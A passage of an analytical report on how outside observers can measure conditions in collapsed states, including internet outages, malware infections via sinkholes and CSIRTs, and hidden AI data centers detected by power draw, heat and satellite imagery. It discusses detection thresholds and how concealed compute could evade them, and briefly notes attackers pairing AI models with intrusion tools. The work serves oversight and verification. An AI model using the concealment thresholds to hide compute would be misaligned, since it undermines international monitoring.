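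A Starlink terminal sends its traffic through a satellite to SpaceX's own ground equipment, so it doesn't need Sudatel's cables or Zain's towers. The signals for those companies can therefore fall to zero while witnesses are still sending out videos. Fighters can also cut off a town that already depends on a few smuggled terminals by seizing them, without changing the Sudanese operators' signals.

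National figures include Starlink users only if the measurement project assigns their IP addresses to the right country. IODA locates addresses with a commercial database. Many terminals in Sudan were smuggled in and ran on Starlink's roaming service, so a database may well list some of their addresses under another country.

This seems to have happened in Sudan. Starlink's share of the country's internet market rose from 0 per cent in April 2025 to 27 per cent in March 2026, making it the second-largest provider, according to the Internet Society's *It's Exam Season in Sudan, and That Means Internet Shutdowns*. But in 2024 Global Voices had already described Starlink as the main provider in RSF-held areas. Both can be fully accurate only if those areas had almost no internet users. Some of the rise is probably real growth, and some is probably existing terminals that only later began to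 count as Sudanese.

SpaceX must have a much better idea of where its terminals are. In April 2024 it announced that it would block terminals in countries where it had no licence, including Sudan, and it could hardly do that without knowing which terminals were there. An outside observer would learn more about how many people in Darfur were online from the company's records than from all three of IODA's signals.

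## Foreign cyber emergency teams and malware detection networks

Foreign cyber emergency teams and malware detection networks can often learn more about a machine than IODA can, at least when the machine carries malware that someone has already studied. They can do this from abroad because most malware has to contact other machines over the internet to fetch instructions, send out stolen files or find new victims.

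### How outsiders see an infection

Antivirus programs report suspicious files to the companies that make them. These reports, called telemetry, can be very detailed. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022) compared one company's telemetry with the files that people submit to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs. In one month, the telemetry covered 686.5 million files, 17 times as many as VirusTotal. The company's software raised alerts about 1.9 million malicious files on 905,000 devices. But the company could see only the devices that ran its product.

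A sinkhole is a server that receives the traffic that infected machines would otherwise send to their controller. Police or researchers take over a web domain or server that criminals used to send commands, then record which machines try to connect. This works even if the owner of an infected machine has never installed any security software.

Internet-wide scans look for machines that are exposed to attack. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that sends free security reports to network operators and governments, scans 3.7 billion addresses a day, trying 148 ports (numbered entry points for different services) on each. About 381 million respond, or roughly one in ten, according to Shadowserver. Researchers also run honeypots, which are decoy machines with no real users. If a computer in Khartoum tries to break into a honeypot in Frankfurt, someone is probably misusing that computer.

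| Method | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | The malicious file and the machine it is on | Machines without that company's product |
| Sinkholes | Addresses of machines with known malware | Malware whose controller nobody has taken over |
| Internet-wide scans | Exposed services, often with known weaknesses | Most machines behind routers and firewalls |
| Honeypots | Addresses that scan or attack the decoy | Malware that attacks only chosen targets |

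### One machine's call to a sinkhole

Suppose a bookkeeper at a trading company in Port Sudan opens an infected attachment. The malware tries to fetch instructions from a domain that foreign police seized months ago and pointed at a sinkhole. If everything works, this is what follows:

1. The bookkeeper's computer connects to the sinkhole, which records the time, the company's public internet address and the type of malware.
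2. Shadowserver looks up the network and country that the address belongs to, and adds the connection to its daily report.
3. Sudan's national CSIRT receives the report and emails the internet provider.
4. The provider checks which customer was using that address at that moment, and phones the trading company.
5. Someone there disconnects the computer and removes the malware.

Ireland's CSIRT similarly uses Shadowserver's data to identify the responsible network operator from the address, then emails the operator with advice, according to NCSC Ireland. PacNOG's *Cyber Civil Defense*, a presentation for Pacific network operators, describes how one network's staff learned from a Shadowserver report that 19 of its computers had the Torpig malware and immediately took them offline.

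An entry in a sinkhole report is good evidence of infection but not proof. Shadowserver's *Sinkhole Events Report* says that only infected machines and security researchers should appear in it. Shadowserver's *Sinkhole HTTP Events Report*, which covers sinkholes that receive web traffic, warns that these may also record web crawlers, the programs that search engines use to index pages.

Sinkholes can keep revealing old infections for years but give no warning of new malware. In May 2018, US authorities and companies sinkholed VPNFilter, which infected routers and similar devices. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* shows that the organization was still sending daily reports of those infections in February 2022. That month, British and US agencies announced that they had found a more advanced replacement, Cyclops Blink. A machine that carried only the new malware would not have appeared in the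 VPNFilter reports, so Shadowserver had to issue a special report listing the addresses that were probably infected.

### When nobody passes on the warning

Shadowserver can list the bookkeeper's computer in its report without any help from the Sudanese government, but the warning is useful only if someone in Sudan receives it. The internet provider could get it directly if it has signed up for reports. Senki's *Optimize Shadowserver's Value* advises subscribers to update their contacts and address ranges every quarter, which a provider whose engineers fled Khartoum in 2023 may not have done.

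National CSIRTs have become much more common. In February 2020, Shadowserver had just signed up its 107th national team. By 2025 it was serving 201 teams from 135 countries, which covered 175 countries and territories, according to its *Collaborative response to emerging critical RCE vulnerabilities in exposed edge devices*. Some places must therefore depend on a team based elsewhere. Dominioni and Hinkel (2025) found in *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* that 96 per cent of European countries had a national CSIRT, compared with 87 per cent in Asia, 59 per cent in Africa and 43 per cent in Oceania.

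An August 2025 list of national cyber emergency teams includes Sudan, Libya and Somalia, but not Yemen. It draws partly on the records of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the main international association of such teams, so FIRST probably had no Yemeni national team then. The list also draws on other directories, so it doesn't establish that the Sudanese, Libyan or Somali team belongs to FIRST. Membership would be useful evidence that a team functions, because FIRST's *Guidelines for the Membership Application Process* require two sponsors, one of which visits the applicant. That visit would be difficult to arrange in a war. In 2026 FIRST had more than 837 member teams in 115 countries, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported, so dozens of countries had none.

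Being on the list doesn't show that a team can do its job. Somalia's entry must refer to SomCERT/CC, which the National Communications Authority set up in May 2019 as the country's first national team, according to Cyber Policy Portal's *Somalia Computer Emergency Response Team/Coordination Center (SomCERT/CC)*. On 7 March 2026 the prime minister inaugurated another team, SOMCIRT, under the same authority, and the Somali National News Agency called it the country's first. Officials may have been rebranding the old team, or the old team may have done so little that nobody counted it. The new team has a firmer legal basis, because a cybersecurity law that parliament approved in January 2026 requires it, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Somalia Strengthens Cyber Defenses with Launch of National Incident Response Center* (2026). But a legal mandate doesn't guarantee money for analysts, and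 a team of two that receives a report of several hundred infected addresses every morning will probably deal with the banks and ministries and leave the rest.

Sudan's telecommunications regulator set up the country's team in 2010, partly to be a "trusted focal point", according to Cyber Policy Portal's *Sudan Computer Emergency Response Team (Sudan CERT)*. The team has issued warnings during the war, including one telling small and medium-sized businesses that attackers were exploiting operating systems that lacked security updates (Sudan-CERT, *Authority Issues Urgent Warning About New Ransomware Targeting SME Sector*, 2025). So the bookkeeper in Port Sudan, where the government has been based, might well get a call. But in Darfur, the phone companies that would have to trace the customer have stopped operating.

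Libya has had a national cyber emergency team since 2013, according to Cyber Policy Portal's *Libya Computer Emergency Readiness Team (Libya-CERT)*. But rival administrations govern the country's east and west, and Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2022* (2022) describes a prime minister in Tripoli who refused to give way to one chosen by the eastern parliament. Libya-CERT is part of a state security authority, NISSA, according to the Council of Europe's *Politiques / stratégies en matière de cybercriminalité*. An internet provider in Benghazi, in the east, might ignore the team's emails or suspect the western administration of trying to identify its customers. Yemen is similarly divided. Houthi forces took the capital and the main internet provider in 2014, so a CSIRT set up by the internationally recognized government would have little power over most Yemeni connections.

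That suspicion would be reasonable, because a list of poorly protected machines is useful for breaking into them as well as for repairing them. If a foreign team sends Sudan's national CSIRT a list of weak machines in RSF territory, it is giving that list to one side in a war. Dominioni and Hinkel interviewed staff of 12 national CSIRTs, none in a collapsed state, and reported that cooperation already suffers when a team is too close to the military or when governments have opposing foreign policies. Teams sometimes answer a foreign request only once the problem has started to spread to their own networks.

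When no competent national team is available, a "CSIRT of last resort" can step in. Dominioni and Hinkel give the African Forum of Computer Emergency Response Teams as an example. It can email a Sudanese provider, as anyone can, but it has no authority to make the provider act.

### Why the data thin out in poor countries

Several biases make a poor or war-torn country look less infected than it is. Security companies have few paying customers there, and people using pirated software may block it from connecting to its maker. Few organizations run honeypots or other sensors locally, so malware that spreads only within the country can go unseen. Infected machines without power or an internet connection can't contact a sinkhole.

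Mobile networks also hide infections because many phones share one address, so a sinkhole that counts addresses could record 300 infected phones as one. Counting addresses can also overstate infections, because many providers give a customer a new address every few days. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who took control of the Torpig botnet for ten days in 2009, saw about 1.2 million addresses but only about 180,000 infected machines.

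*Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) ranked the Netherlands against 61 other countries using the average number of addresses seen each day, adjusted for the number of internet users. Daily counts greatly reduce the double counting that affected the Torpig figure. But they don't correct for phones that share an address, so the method would be much less reliable in a mostly mobile market such as Sudan.

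Few published studies measure the bias between countries. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) notes that reported infection rates vary a lot by region, but that little research has examined whether bias in malware detectors' training data is part of the reason. Other studies address different kinds of bias. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* found that VirusTotal's files were clearly more likely to be malicious than those on customers' machines. *Am I Infected?* (2025) studied a service that helped about 115,000 people check their home devices, and warned that its users were probably more careful about security than average. Neither result shows how much to adjust a count from Somalia.

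It is easier to show how large the effect could be. Suppose countries A and B each have a million computers, and 5 per cent of the computers in each are infected. A security company has its product on 20 per cent of the computers in A but only 2 per cent in B, and the product catches every infection:

infections seen = computers × share covered × infection rate

A: 1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 10,000

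B: 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1,000

A map of the raw counts would make B look ten times cleaner. The company can correct this by dividing by the number of computers it covers, which gives 5 per cent for both countries. But the correction works only if its customers are typical of each country. If B's few customers are mostly banks with good technicians, perhaps only 1 per cent of their computers are infected. The company would then see 200 infections and report a rate one-fifth of the true figure.

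Low coverage does more harm when the malware is rare. Suppose a new kind infects just 20 randomly chosen computers in each country. The chance that the company covers at least one of them is:

A: 1 − 0.80²⁰ ≈ 0.99

B: 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

The company will almost certainly find the malware in A but will probably miss it entirely in B. If it does miss it, a correction factor can't help, because zero detections multiplied by any number is still zero.

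Ransomware records are one example of thin data. Gangs often publish victims' names to press them to pay, and the website Ransomware.live collects these names. It listed four victims for Sudan, all found in 2024, including the conglomerate DAL Group and the Kenana Sugar Company. It also listed four for Libya, but one of those, by the site's own description, is an Egyptian oil company. Ransomware gangs may have little interest in countries where few businesses can pay. The low numbers could also mean that victims paid quickly, or that gangs didn't bother to name small businesses. Sudan-CERT evidently thought attacks on smaller businesses were common enough to justify an urgent warning.

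### What foreign teams do once a government invites them

Foreign specialists can learn far more from inside a network than from a sinkhole. They copy disks and logs before anyone wipes them, work out how the attackers got in, look for other machines the attackers reached, and help rebuild the systems. To do so they need passwords, a map of the network and local staff who know what each server is for.

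The United States and France sent specialists to Montenegro at its request after an attack disrupted its government's systems in August 2022. Montenegro was a NATO member and had a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, records helping to set up. Even so, it was hard to establish who was responsible. Montenegrin officials at first blamed Russia, while a criminal gang called Cuba claimed part of the attack.

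Vanuatu, which had far fewer resources, lost its government email and websites for weeks after a cyberattack in November 2022. Civil servants used paper and private email accounts instead, and Australia sent a team to help restore the systems. The attack had disabled the government's computers, but ministers could still ask for help and officials could still let the Australians into the server room.

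A team from the US military's Cyber Command began working in Ukraine in December 2021. It searched for intruders alongside Ukrainian staff, on networks that Ukraine had opened to it. The team left shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and Americans then continued to help remotely. They could do this because Ukrainian technicians were still running the networks and could act on the advice.

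A team probably couldn't do the same in RSF-held Darfur. Sudan's recognized government could legally invite one but couldn't get it into a building there. The RSF could let it in, but few governments would want to accept its invitation or send their staff. In Libya, a team with permission from Tripoli might still need a separate agreement with whoever guards a data center in the east.

Outsiders can occasionally remove malware without an invitation. After police seized the servers behind the Emotet botnet in 2021, German investigators used them to send infected machines around the world an update that removed it. This method requires control of the attackers' servers and raises awkward legal questions about changing computers in other countries. Removing the malware also doesn't fix the weakness that let it in, so a cleaned computer in Port Sudan could be infected again the next week.

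### More attacks since September 2026

These teams have recently had more attacks to sort through. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers are combining cheap AI models with software designed for testing an organization's defences. They reportedly used Artex, the most prominent of these tools, to compromise the European Commission in October. The tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run.

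This is a sudden change. Three weeks earlier, officials had pointed to a surge in newly discovered software weaknesses but said that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible because the NCSC found that the attackers were using old weaknesses, not the newly discovered ones.

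The NCSC described what it had seen from Britain, and the rise may be smaller in Sudan. But the agency also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of it, and good practice depends on someone installing updates and reading alerts. An automated search would find unpatched computers like those Sudan-CERT warned about. Once infected, they may stay infected for a long time and can be used to attack other countries.

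The extra volume makes unusual activity harder for outside observers to notice. Suppose a honeypot network records 1,000 attacks a day from Sudanese addresses, and an analyst has time to examine 100 of them, chosen at random. If only one attack matters, she has a one-in-ten chance of examining it. If the total rises to 5,000, her chance falls to one in fifty. She can improve her chances by using software to discard familiar attacks. This should work well for now, because the NCSC describes current AI tools as noisy and easy to detect, but it also warns that future tools may be built for stealth.

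## Finding hidden data centers by their power, heat and light

A server that never contacts a sinkhole or attacks a honeypot still needs electricity, and it turns nearly all of it into heat. Outsiders might therefore find a building with many AI chips in Libya or Darfur even if they never noticed its internet traffic. Their chances depend mostly on how many chips the building holds.

### Power in, heat out

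Computers do almost no mechanical work, so the energy they draw ends up as heat. A building with 10 MW of servers must remove about 10 MW of heat, as much as 5,000 two-kilowatt room heaters produce. Moving that heat outdoors takes a lot of equipment, much of it on the roof or beside the building.

Researchers often measure AI data centers in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and needs about 1 kW of electricity before cooling. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) derives that figure from a server with eight of these chips, which has a rated power of 10.2 kW, or about 1.28 kW per chip, and in practice runs at about 80 per cent of its rating. Cooling adds 30 to 110 per cent. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, so a data center of a given capacity is gradually getting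 harder to find by its power use.

The load is also unusually steady. Engineers describe steadiness with the load factor:

load factor = average load / peak load

A shop or office that closes at night typically has a load factor of about 0.5, while servers running around the clock have one close to 1.

### Light and heat from orbit

| Image | Width of one pixel | What it can show | Main weakness |
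|---|---|---|---|
| Night-light | 500–750 m | Towns and districts gaining or losing electric light | Can't separate one building from its neighbours |
| Public thermal | About 100 m | Large, hot industrial sites | Mixes a building's heat with that of the ground around it |
| Commercial thermal | 3.5 m | Hot cooling units, and whether a known site is running | Someone has to pay for it, and cloud blocks it |
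| Commercial optical | 30–50 cm | Cooling units, generators, substations and building work | Rarely shows whether equipment is switched on |

The VIIRS instruments that register fires also record artificial light at night. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the floor area of a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 2,000 square metres. That is less than one per cent of a 500-metre pixel. Data centers have few windows, so most of the light a satellite records from one comes from lamps in the yard, which guards could switch off. Light in a pixel could also come from a market, a gas flare or an army camp.

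Night-light images are much better at showing when a whole town has lost power than at identifying a single building. A bright spot in a blacked-out town might deserve a closer look, but it would more often be a hospital or a barracks with a generator than a data center.

Heat is a more direct trace. The US Landsat satellites provide free thermal images with pixels about 100 metres wide. Spread over one pixel, 10 MW of heat is 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as the midday sun delivers. The heat from 100 kW of servers is only 10 watts per square metre. A satellite would record less than these figures, because its sensor measures infrared radiation from surfaces, and cooling fans carry most of the heat away in moving air.

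The British company SatVu sells thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, taken by day or night, according to DataCentreNews UK. About 800 SatVu pixels fit into one Landsat pixel, so an analyst can distinguish a row of hot cooling units from the roof next to it. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises the images as a way to detect the day a new data center starts running. This is plausible, and optical images often can't show when that happens. Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared, though, so the company's promise of monitoring "regardless of weather" is overstated.

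A thermal image might even reveal a single container of servers if someone aimed the satellite at it. But a bakery, a diesel generator or a cold store would also look warm, so the analyst would still have to work out what was producing the heat.

### How Epoch AI catalogues data centers

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, the search usually starts with text rather than images. Staff read company announcements, news, social media and other databases until they have at least a rough location. For example, they learned from the New York Times that Amazon was building in Mississippi, then read that some of the sites were in Madison County. They searched satellite images of the area, found freshly cleared land with large new buildings, and compared these with an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana.

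Analysts distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. They then compare older and newer images to date each stage of construction.

They also use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers use:

computing power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

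The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and used their model to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion.

The method doesn't always work so well. When the analysts mistook one type of cooling for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI estimates that 80 per cent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Outdoor fans are the most useful visual clue, but Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious ones and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

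As of 3 December 2026, the database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024, so this figure isn't a detection rate. But it shows how much is missing from a catalogue that experts compile with access to permits, local newspapers and company statements. In RSF-held Darfur there would be no permit to find, and any local reporter who wrote about a data center would be taking a serious risk.

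### Size thresholds

The visible signs fade as a data center gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compared three sizes, using 1 kW per H100-equivalent:

| H100-equivalents | Power before cooling | Cooling equipment outside | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Few buildings of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Box-shaped chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
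| 100 | 100 kW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | A great many commercial buildings |

A 10,000-chip site stands out because its cooling plant is too big for the building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would be unusual. The cooling plant for a 1,000-chip site could be mistaken for a hospital's. The servers for a 100-chip site all fit into a 12-metre shipping container, with the kind of air conditioning found on 43 per cent of US commercial buildings.

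These comparisons might somewhat understate how easy detection would be in a collapsed state. Few buildings in western Sudan have a large chiller plant, so 1 MW of new cooling equipment could be easier to spot there than in Ohio. But an analyst would first have to learn what ordinary roofs in the area look like, and might have no one to ask about unusual ones.

The main evidence for the 10 MW threshold is an image classifier that the AI researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample included no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the threshold rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

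The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier, which a searcher would need. Suppose a country has 20,000 buildings of roughly the right size and one of them is a hidden data center. A classifier that wrongly flags one ordinary building in a hundred would produce about 200 false alarms along with the one correct result. In Virginia, someone could drive past all of them in a few weeks, but in a war zone, an analyst would have to rule out most of them using more images.

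All these thresholds assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers can't rule out even a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Vibration or noise sensors can help confirm a suspicion, but someone has to place them near the building, so they are of little use for searching a country.

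### Finding 26 kilowatts on a working grid

An electricity company can find much smaller sites than a satellite analyst can. Parshall studied clusters of only 16 H100-equivalents, the largest that could go unregistered under one proposed international agreement on AI. With an allowance of 60 per cent for cooling, such a cluster needs:

16 × 1 kW × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW

The average American household uses about 1.2 kW, so 26 kW on a home's meter would be hard to overlook. It would stand out less on a business meter, since about 943,000 US commercial buildings average more than 25 kW, but such a steady load is unusual. In a sample of 796 metered buildings averaging at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor (average power divided by peak power) above 0.9 in a typical month.

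Estimates of how many buildings an inspector would have to visit range from fewer than ten to nearly 4,000. The higher figure applies the sample's rate of six in 796, or about 0.8 per cent, to the roughly 492,000 US buildings of that size. The lower figure is implied by a computer model of the national building stock. The model probably leaves out some unusual buildings, while the 796 are a convenience sample and may not be representative. Even 4,000 visits would be manageable for the United States.

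Some operators steal power instead of paying for it, so their use never appears on a bill. The utility can look for them by measuring what enters a line and subtracting what the customers' meters record:

unexplained load = power entering the line − metered use − normal losses

After Parshall subtracted the known loads in this way from Caltech campus data, a sudden 26 kW change was five to seven times larger than the background noise. Before the subtraction, ordinary equipment made the readings from a 1 MW substation meter jump by 30 to 53 kW during the day, which would hide the cluster switching on.

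Monitoring a national grid would also produce many false alarms. The United States has about 200,000 lines that carry power from substations to customers, so one false alarm per line per day would add up to six million a month. A cluster behind a bigger customer's meter would be even harder to find, and Parshall concludes that inspectors would have to visit a sample of possible hosts.

Utilities already find loads of about this size. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh a year, according to Parshall, who estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kW. BC Hydro, the province's utility, compared readings from about 9,000 devices on its grid with readings from its customers' meters, and cut the theft by over 80 per cent. Much of the early improvement came from the smart meters, before the utility began comparing whole lines. In a report to parliament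 on power theft by cryptocurrency miners, Malaysia's national utility said it had detected 13,827 sites, DW reported in 2025.

Engineers in Dagestan, in southern Russia, used an internet shutdown to detect cryptocurrency miners, who run computers that compete to solve mathematical puzzles for payment. The computers need an internet connection to take part. When the engineers cut the connection in two villages without warning, electricity use immediately fell by 3.2 MW, about as much as 900 mining machines would use. The drop showed that there were miners in the villages, but not which houses they were in.

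A meter can sometimes also show what kind of computing a site is doing. Training an AI model repeats the same steps, so the power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed software to follow that rhythm as it drifts, and tested it on simulated data because they had no real measurements. A trained model that only answers requests wouldn't produce the same rhythm, and the meter couldn't show whether a person or an AI was giving the orders.

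All this depends on a metered grid and a utility willing to share its records. Parshall assumes that the grid and customer data can be trusted, and leaves out power that people generate themselves. Much of Sudan has neither such a grid nor such a utility, and the RSF has little reason to let foreigners install meters.

### Libya's national estimate

Libya still has a grid and an electricity company, but neither works well, and cryptocurrency mining has spread there all the same. The New Arab's *Libya cracks down on illegal bitcoin mining amid rapid sector growth* (2025) gives an estimate of 0.855 TWh a year for the country's mining, or about 2 per cent of national electricity output. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average load is:

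855,000 MWh / 8,760 hours ≈ 98 MW

British Columbia's cannabis growers stole almost exactly that much power on average (850 GWh a year, or 97 MW). BC Hydro could trace much of its missing power to particular streets and buildings, whereas outsiders had only a national total for Libya.

The total itself is uncertain. Yousef, in *Blame It on the Bitcoin*, wrote that Libya reportedly mined 0.6 per cent of the world's Bitcoin in 2021, and that Bitcoin mining used about 97 TWh a year worldwide. Multiplying the two gives 0.58 TWh for Libya, or 66 MW. The higher estimate may simply reflect a higher figure for the world, because 0.855 TWh is 0.6 per cent of about 143 TWh. Libyan officials have given far larger numbers:

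| Basis | Average load | Share of Libya's output, if 0.855 TWh is 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 per cent of 97 TWh | 66 MW | 1.4 per cent |
| 0.855 TWh a year | 98 MW | 2 per cent |
| Prime Minister Abdul Hamid Dbeibah | 1,000–1,500 MW | 20–31 per cent |
| An electricity company director | 2,000 MW | 41 per cent |

The New Arab reports the prime minister's figure as "per operation" and the director's as "per transaction". Neither makes sense, since a single 1,000 MW mine would need its own large power station. Both officials presumably meant the total for the whole country. Even as national totals, the figures look too high. Officials also had a reason to exaggerate, because the public was angry about blackouts lasting up to 18 hours a day. Yousef notes that Libya's generating capacity had been declining since 2013 and could meet only two-thirds of peak summer demand, so there would have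 been a serious shortage even without miners.

The low estimates may be too low, though. In 2023, Libyan security forces arrested 50 Chinese nationals and seized an estimated 100,000 mining machines. Iran's grid company has estimated that 240,000 seized machines used 800 MW, or about 3.3 kW each. At that rate, the machines seized in Libya would have used around 330 MW, more than three times the estimate for the whole country. Perhaps the security forces overcounted, many of the machines weren't running, or mining had grown since 2021. A national mining load between several tens and a few hundred megawatts seems most likely.

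So many cryptocurrency miners went to Libya because electricity is cheap there and many people don't pay their bills. In April 2024, authorities in Benghazi seized more than 1,000 machines that reportedly earned $45,000 a month, or about $45 each. At 3.3 kW, one machine uses about 2,400 kWh a month. That electricity would cost less than $10 at Libya's lowest price of $0.004 per kWh, but about $385 at the US average of $0.16.

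The national estimate of 98 MW didn't show where the mines were or how large each one was. A single 98 MW mine would be about ten times the size that satellites can reliably pick out. But the machines seized in Benghazi would have used only about 3.3 MW, about as much as the largest data center that Clymer's classifier missed. Thirty mines of that size would use roughly the same national total, as would a thousand 98 kW mines, each small enough for a shipping container. Prosecutors found another mine inside a steel factory in Zliten, where its power use could easily have been mistaken for the factory's own.

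Libya's utility also has trouble telling miners from everyone else who takes power without paying. Its director described illegal connections to shops, homes and markets, and gangs stealing power lines. Much of the unexplained load on a line could come from ordinary families. Yousef reported that analysts have traced some of the mining to buildings that house government offices, so some officials might not welcome a thorough search.

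Outsiders could make a national estimate only because miners join pools, which share out the work and record where members connect from. Those records can mislead. Cambridge University data showed almost no mining in China in August 2021, after a government ban, and then 22.3 per cent of the world's total in September. Many miners had probably been hiding their location, because that much equipment could hardly have returned in a month. A private AI data center wouldn't join a mining pool, so if 98 MW of AI chips were running in Libya, there might be no national estimate.

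### Two mines in the Mexican mountains

In September 2026, police in the Mexican state of Puebla found a cryptocurrency mine with about 300 machines in Tlaola, a mountain municipality of around 20,000 people. The operators had connected it illegally to a dam in a federal hydroelectric complex. At 3.3 kW each, the machines would have needed about 1 MW. El Imparcial's *Puebla encuentra una segunda granja de criptomonedas en menos de dos meses* (2026) later reported more than a thousand machines, which would have needed over 3 MW.

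*Hallan en México una extraña granja oculta a mitad de la sierra* (RT en Español, 2026) reports that the mine was discovered because it used far more power than the surrounding communities. In *Mexico investigates electricity theft after busting a crypto mining farm* (Chinea, 2026), the head of Puebla's public security agency also mentioned the noise, the remote location and "a very large power connection". He said his agency had already been following reports of mining near the dam, so power use was not the only lead. The police also found eight satellite internet antennas, according to *Aseguran en Puebla inmueble con unos 300 equipos para minería de criptomonedas* (Aristegui Noticias, 2026), so a search of local internet providers' records might not have revealed the mine.

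National figures would not have revealed this mine either. Mexico's electricity commission recorded 6,346 GWh of losses from theft, tampering and illegal connections between January and July 2024, Chinea reports. That averages about 1,240 MW, so a 1 MW mine would account for less than a thousandth of the losses. The load was obvious only in comparison with the low consumption of neighbouring villages.

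Two months later, federal investigators found a second mine 4.3 kilometres away. Novedades de Tabasco's *Cae segunda criptogranja ilegal en Puebla gracias a drones térmicos* (2026) reports that the investigators flew drones with thermal cameras and spotted heat patterns like those of the first site. The second mine had 50 mining units with 100 graphics cards in total. If each card drew 300 watts, together they would have used 30 kW, about as much as Parshall's cluster of 16 AI chips.

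A load that small is far below what satellite analysts can be expected to find by searching a whole country. The investigators found it with drones because they already knew which valley to search and what to look for, and nobody stopped them from flying there. They could then walk in and check. If a hostile armed force held the territory, a foreign team could buy thermal satellite images of the valley, but only if something had already drawn its attention there.

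### Power without a grid

A data center that makes its own electricity won't appear in a utility's records, but it still needs a source of energy. A large diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a 10 MW site would need about 65,000 litres a day, or around two large tanker loads, not counting the power used for cooling. A satellite analyst might notice the storage tanks, and drivers and checkpoint guards would certainly notice the tankers. A 1 MW site would need 6,500 litres a day. A 100 kW site would need 650 litres, or just over three oil drums, which would pass for the supply of a hospital or a busy market.

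Solar power would be cleaner but harder to conceal at large sizes. To supply 10 MW day and night, an operator in the Sahara would need roughly 40 MW of panels plus batteries, covering most of a square kilometre. Supplying 100 kW would take less than a hectare.

Because small sites are hard to find, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends concentrating on the chips instead of the buildings. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count them at the factory and track them to their owners. This would also help inspectors detect an operator who spreads the work over many small sites.

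Researchers have so far traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect that much of the rest could also be traced, which would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A thousand of those would be enough for a data center whose cooling plant looks like a hospital's. A hundred would fit in the back of a lorry, and smugglers can get valuable electronics into Darfur, as they have already done with Starlink terminals.

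## Phone and platform data on displaced people

A mobile network operator has to know roughly where a phone is to connect a call, so the operator's records can show where large numbers of people went after a disaster, sometimes within a day.

### From phones to people

Call detail records are a phone company's log of which tower handled each call, message or data session. They don't include what anyone said. A tower covers roughly 1 to 100 square kilometres, so the log can only place a phone within a neighbourhood or a group of villages.

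Analysts first assign each phone a home, usually the tower it used most often at night in the weeks before the crisis. They then look for phones that start appearing somewhere else and stay there. Finally, they scale up from phones to people:

people displaced = phones that moved × (population / phones in use before the crisis)

Suppose a town has 100,000 people and 40,000 phones, so analysts count each phone as 2.5 people. The richer half of the town owns 30,000 of the phones and the poorer half owns 10,000. If 30,000 poorer people flee, they take about 6,000 phones, and the estimate is 15,000 displaced people, half the true number. If 30,000 richer people flee instead, they take about 18,000 phones, and the estimate is 45,000.

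Now suppose nobody flees, but a tower serving 4,000 phones runs out of fuel. If those phones connect to a tower in the next district, 10,000 people will seem to have moved there. If the phones lose service instead, an analyst who follows individual phones will at least know that she has lost track of them, but one who only counts the active phones in each district will conclude that 10,000 people have left.

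### The Haiti earthquake

The founding study, *Improved Response to Disasters and Outbreaks by Tracking Population Movements* (Bengtsson, Lu and colleagues, 2011), used anonymous records from Digicel, Haiti's largest mobile operator, to track population movements after an earthquake struck the capital, Port-au-Prince, on 12 January 2010. Researchers had previously used phone records to study everyday travel and the spread of malaria, but not the aftermath of a major natural disaster, according to *Can Mobile Phone Data Improve Emergency Response to Natural Disasters?*

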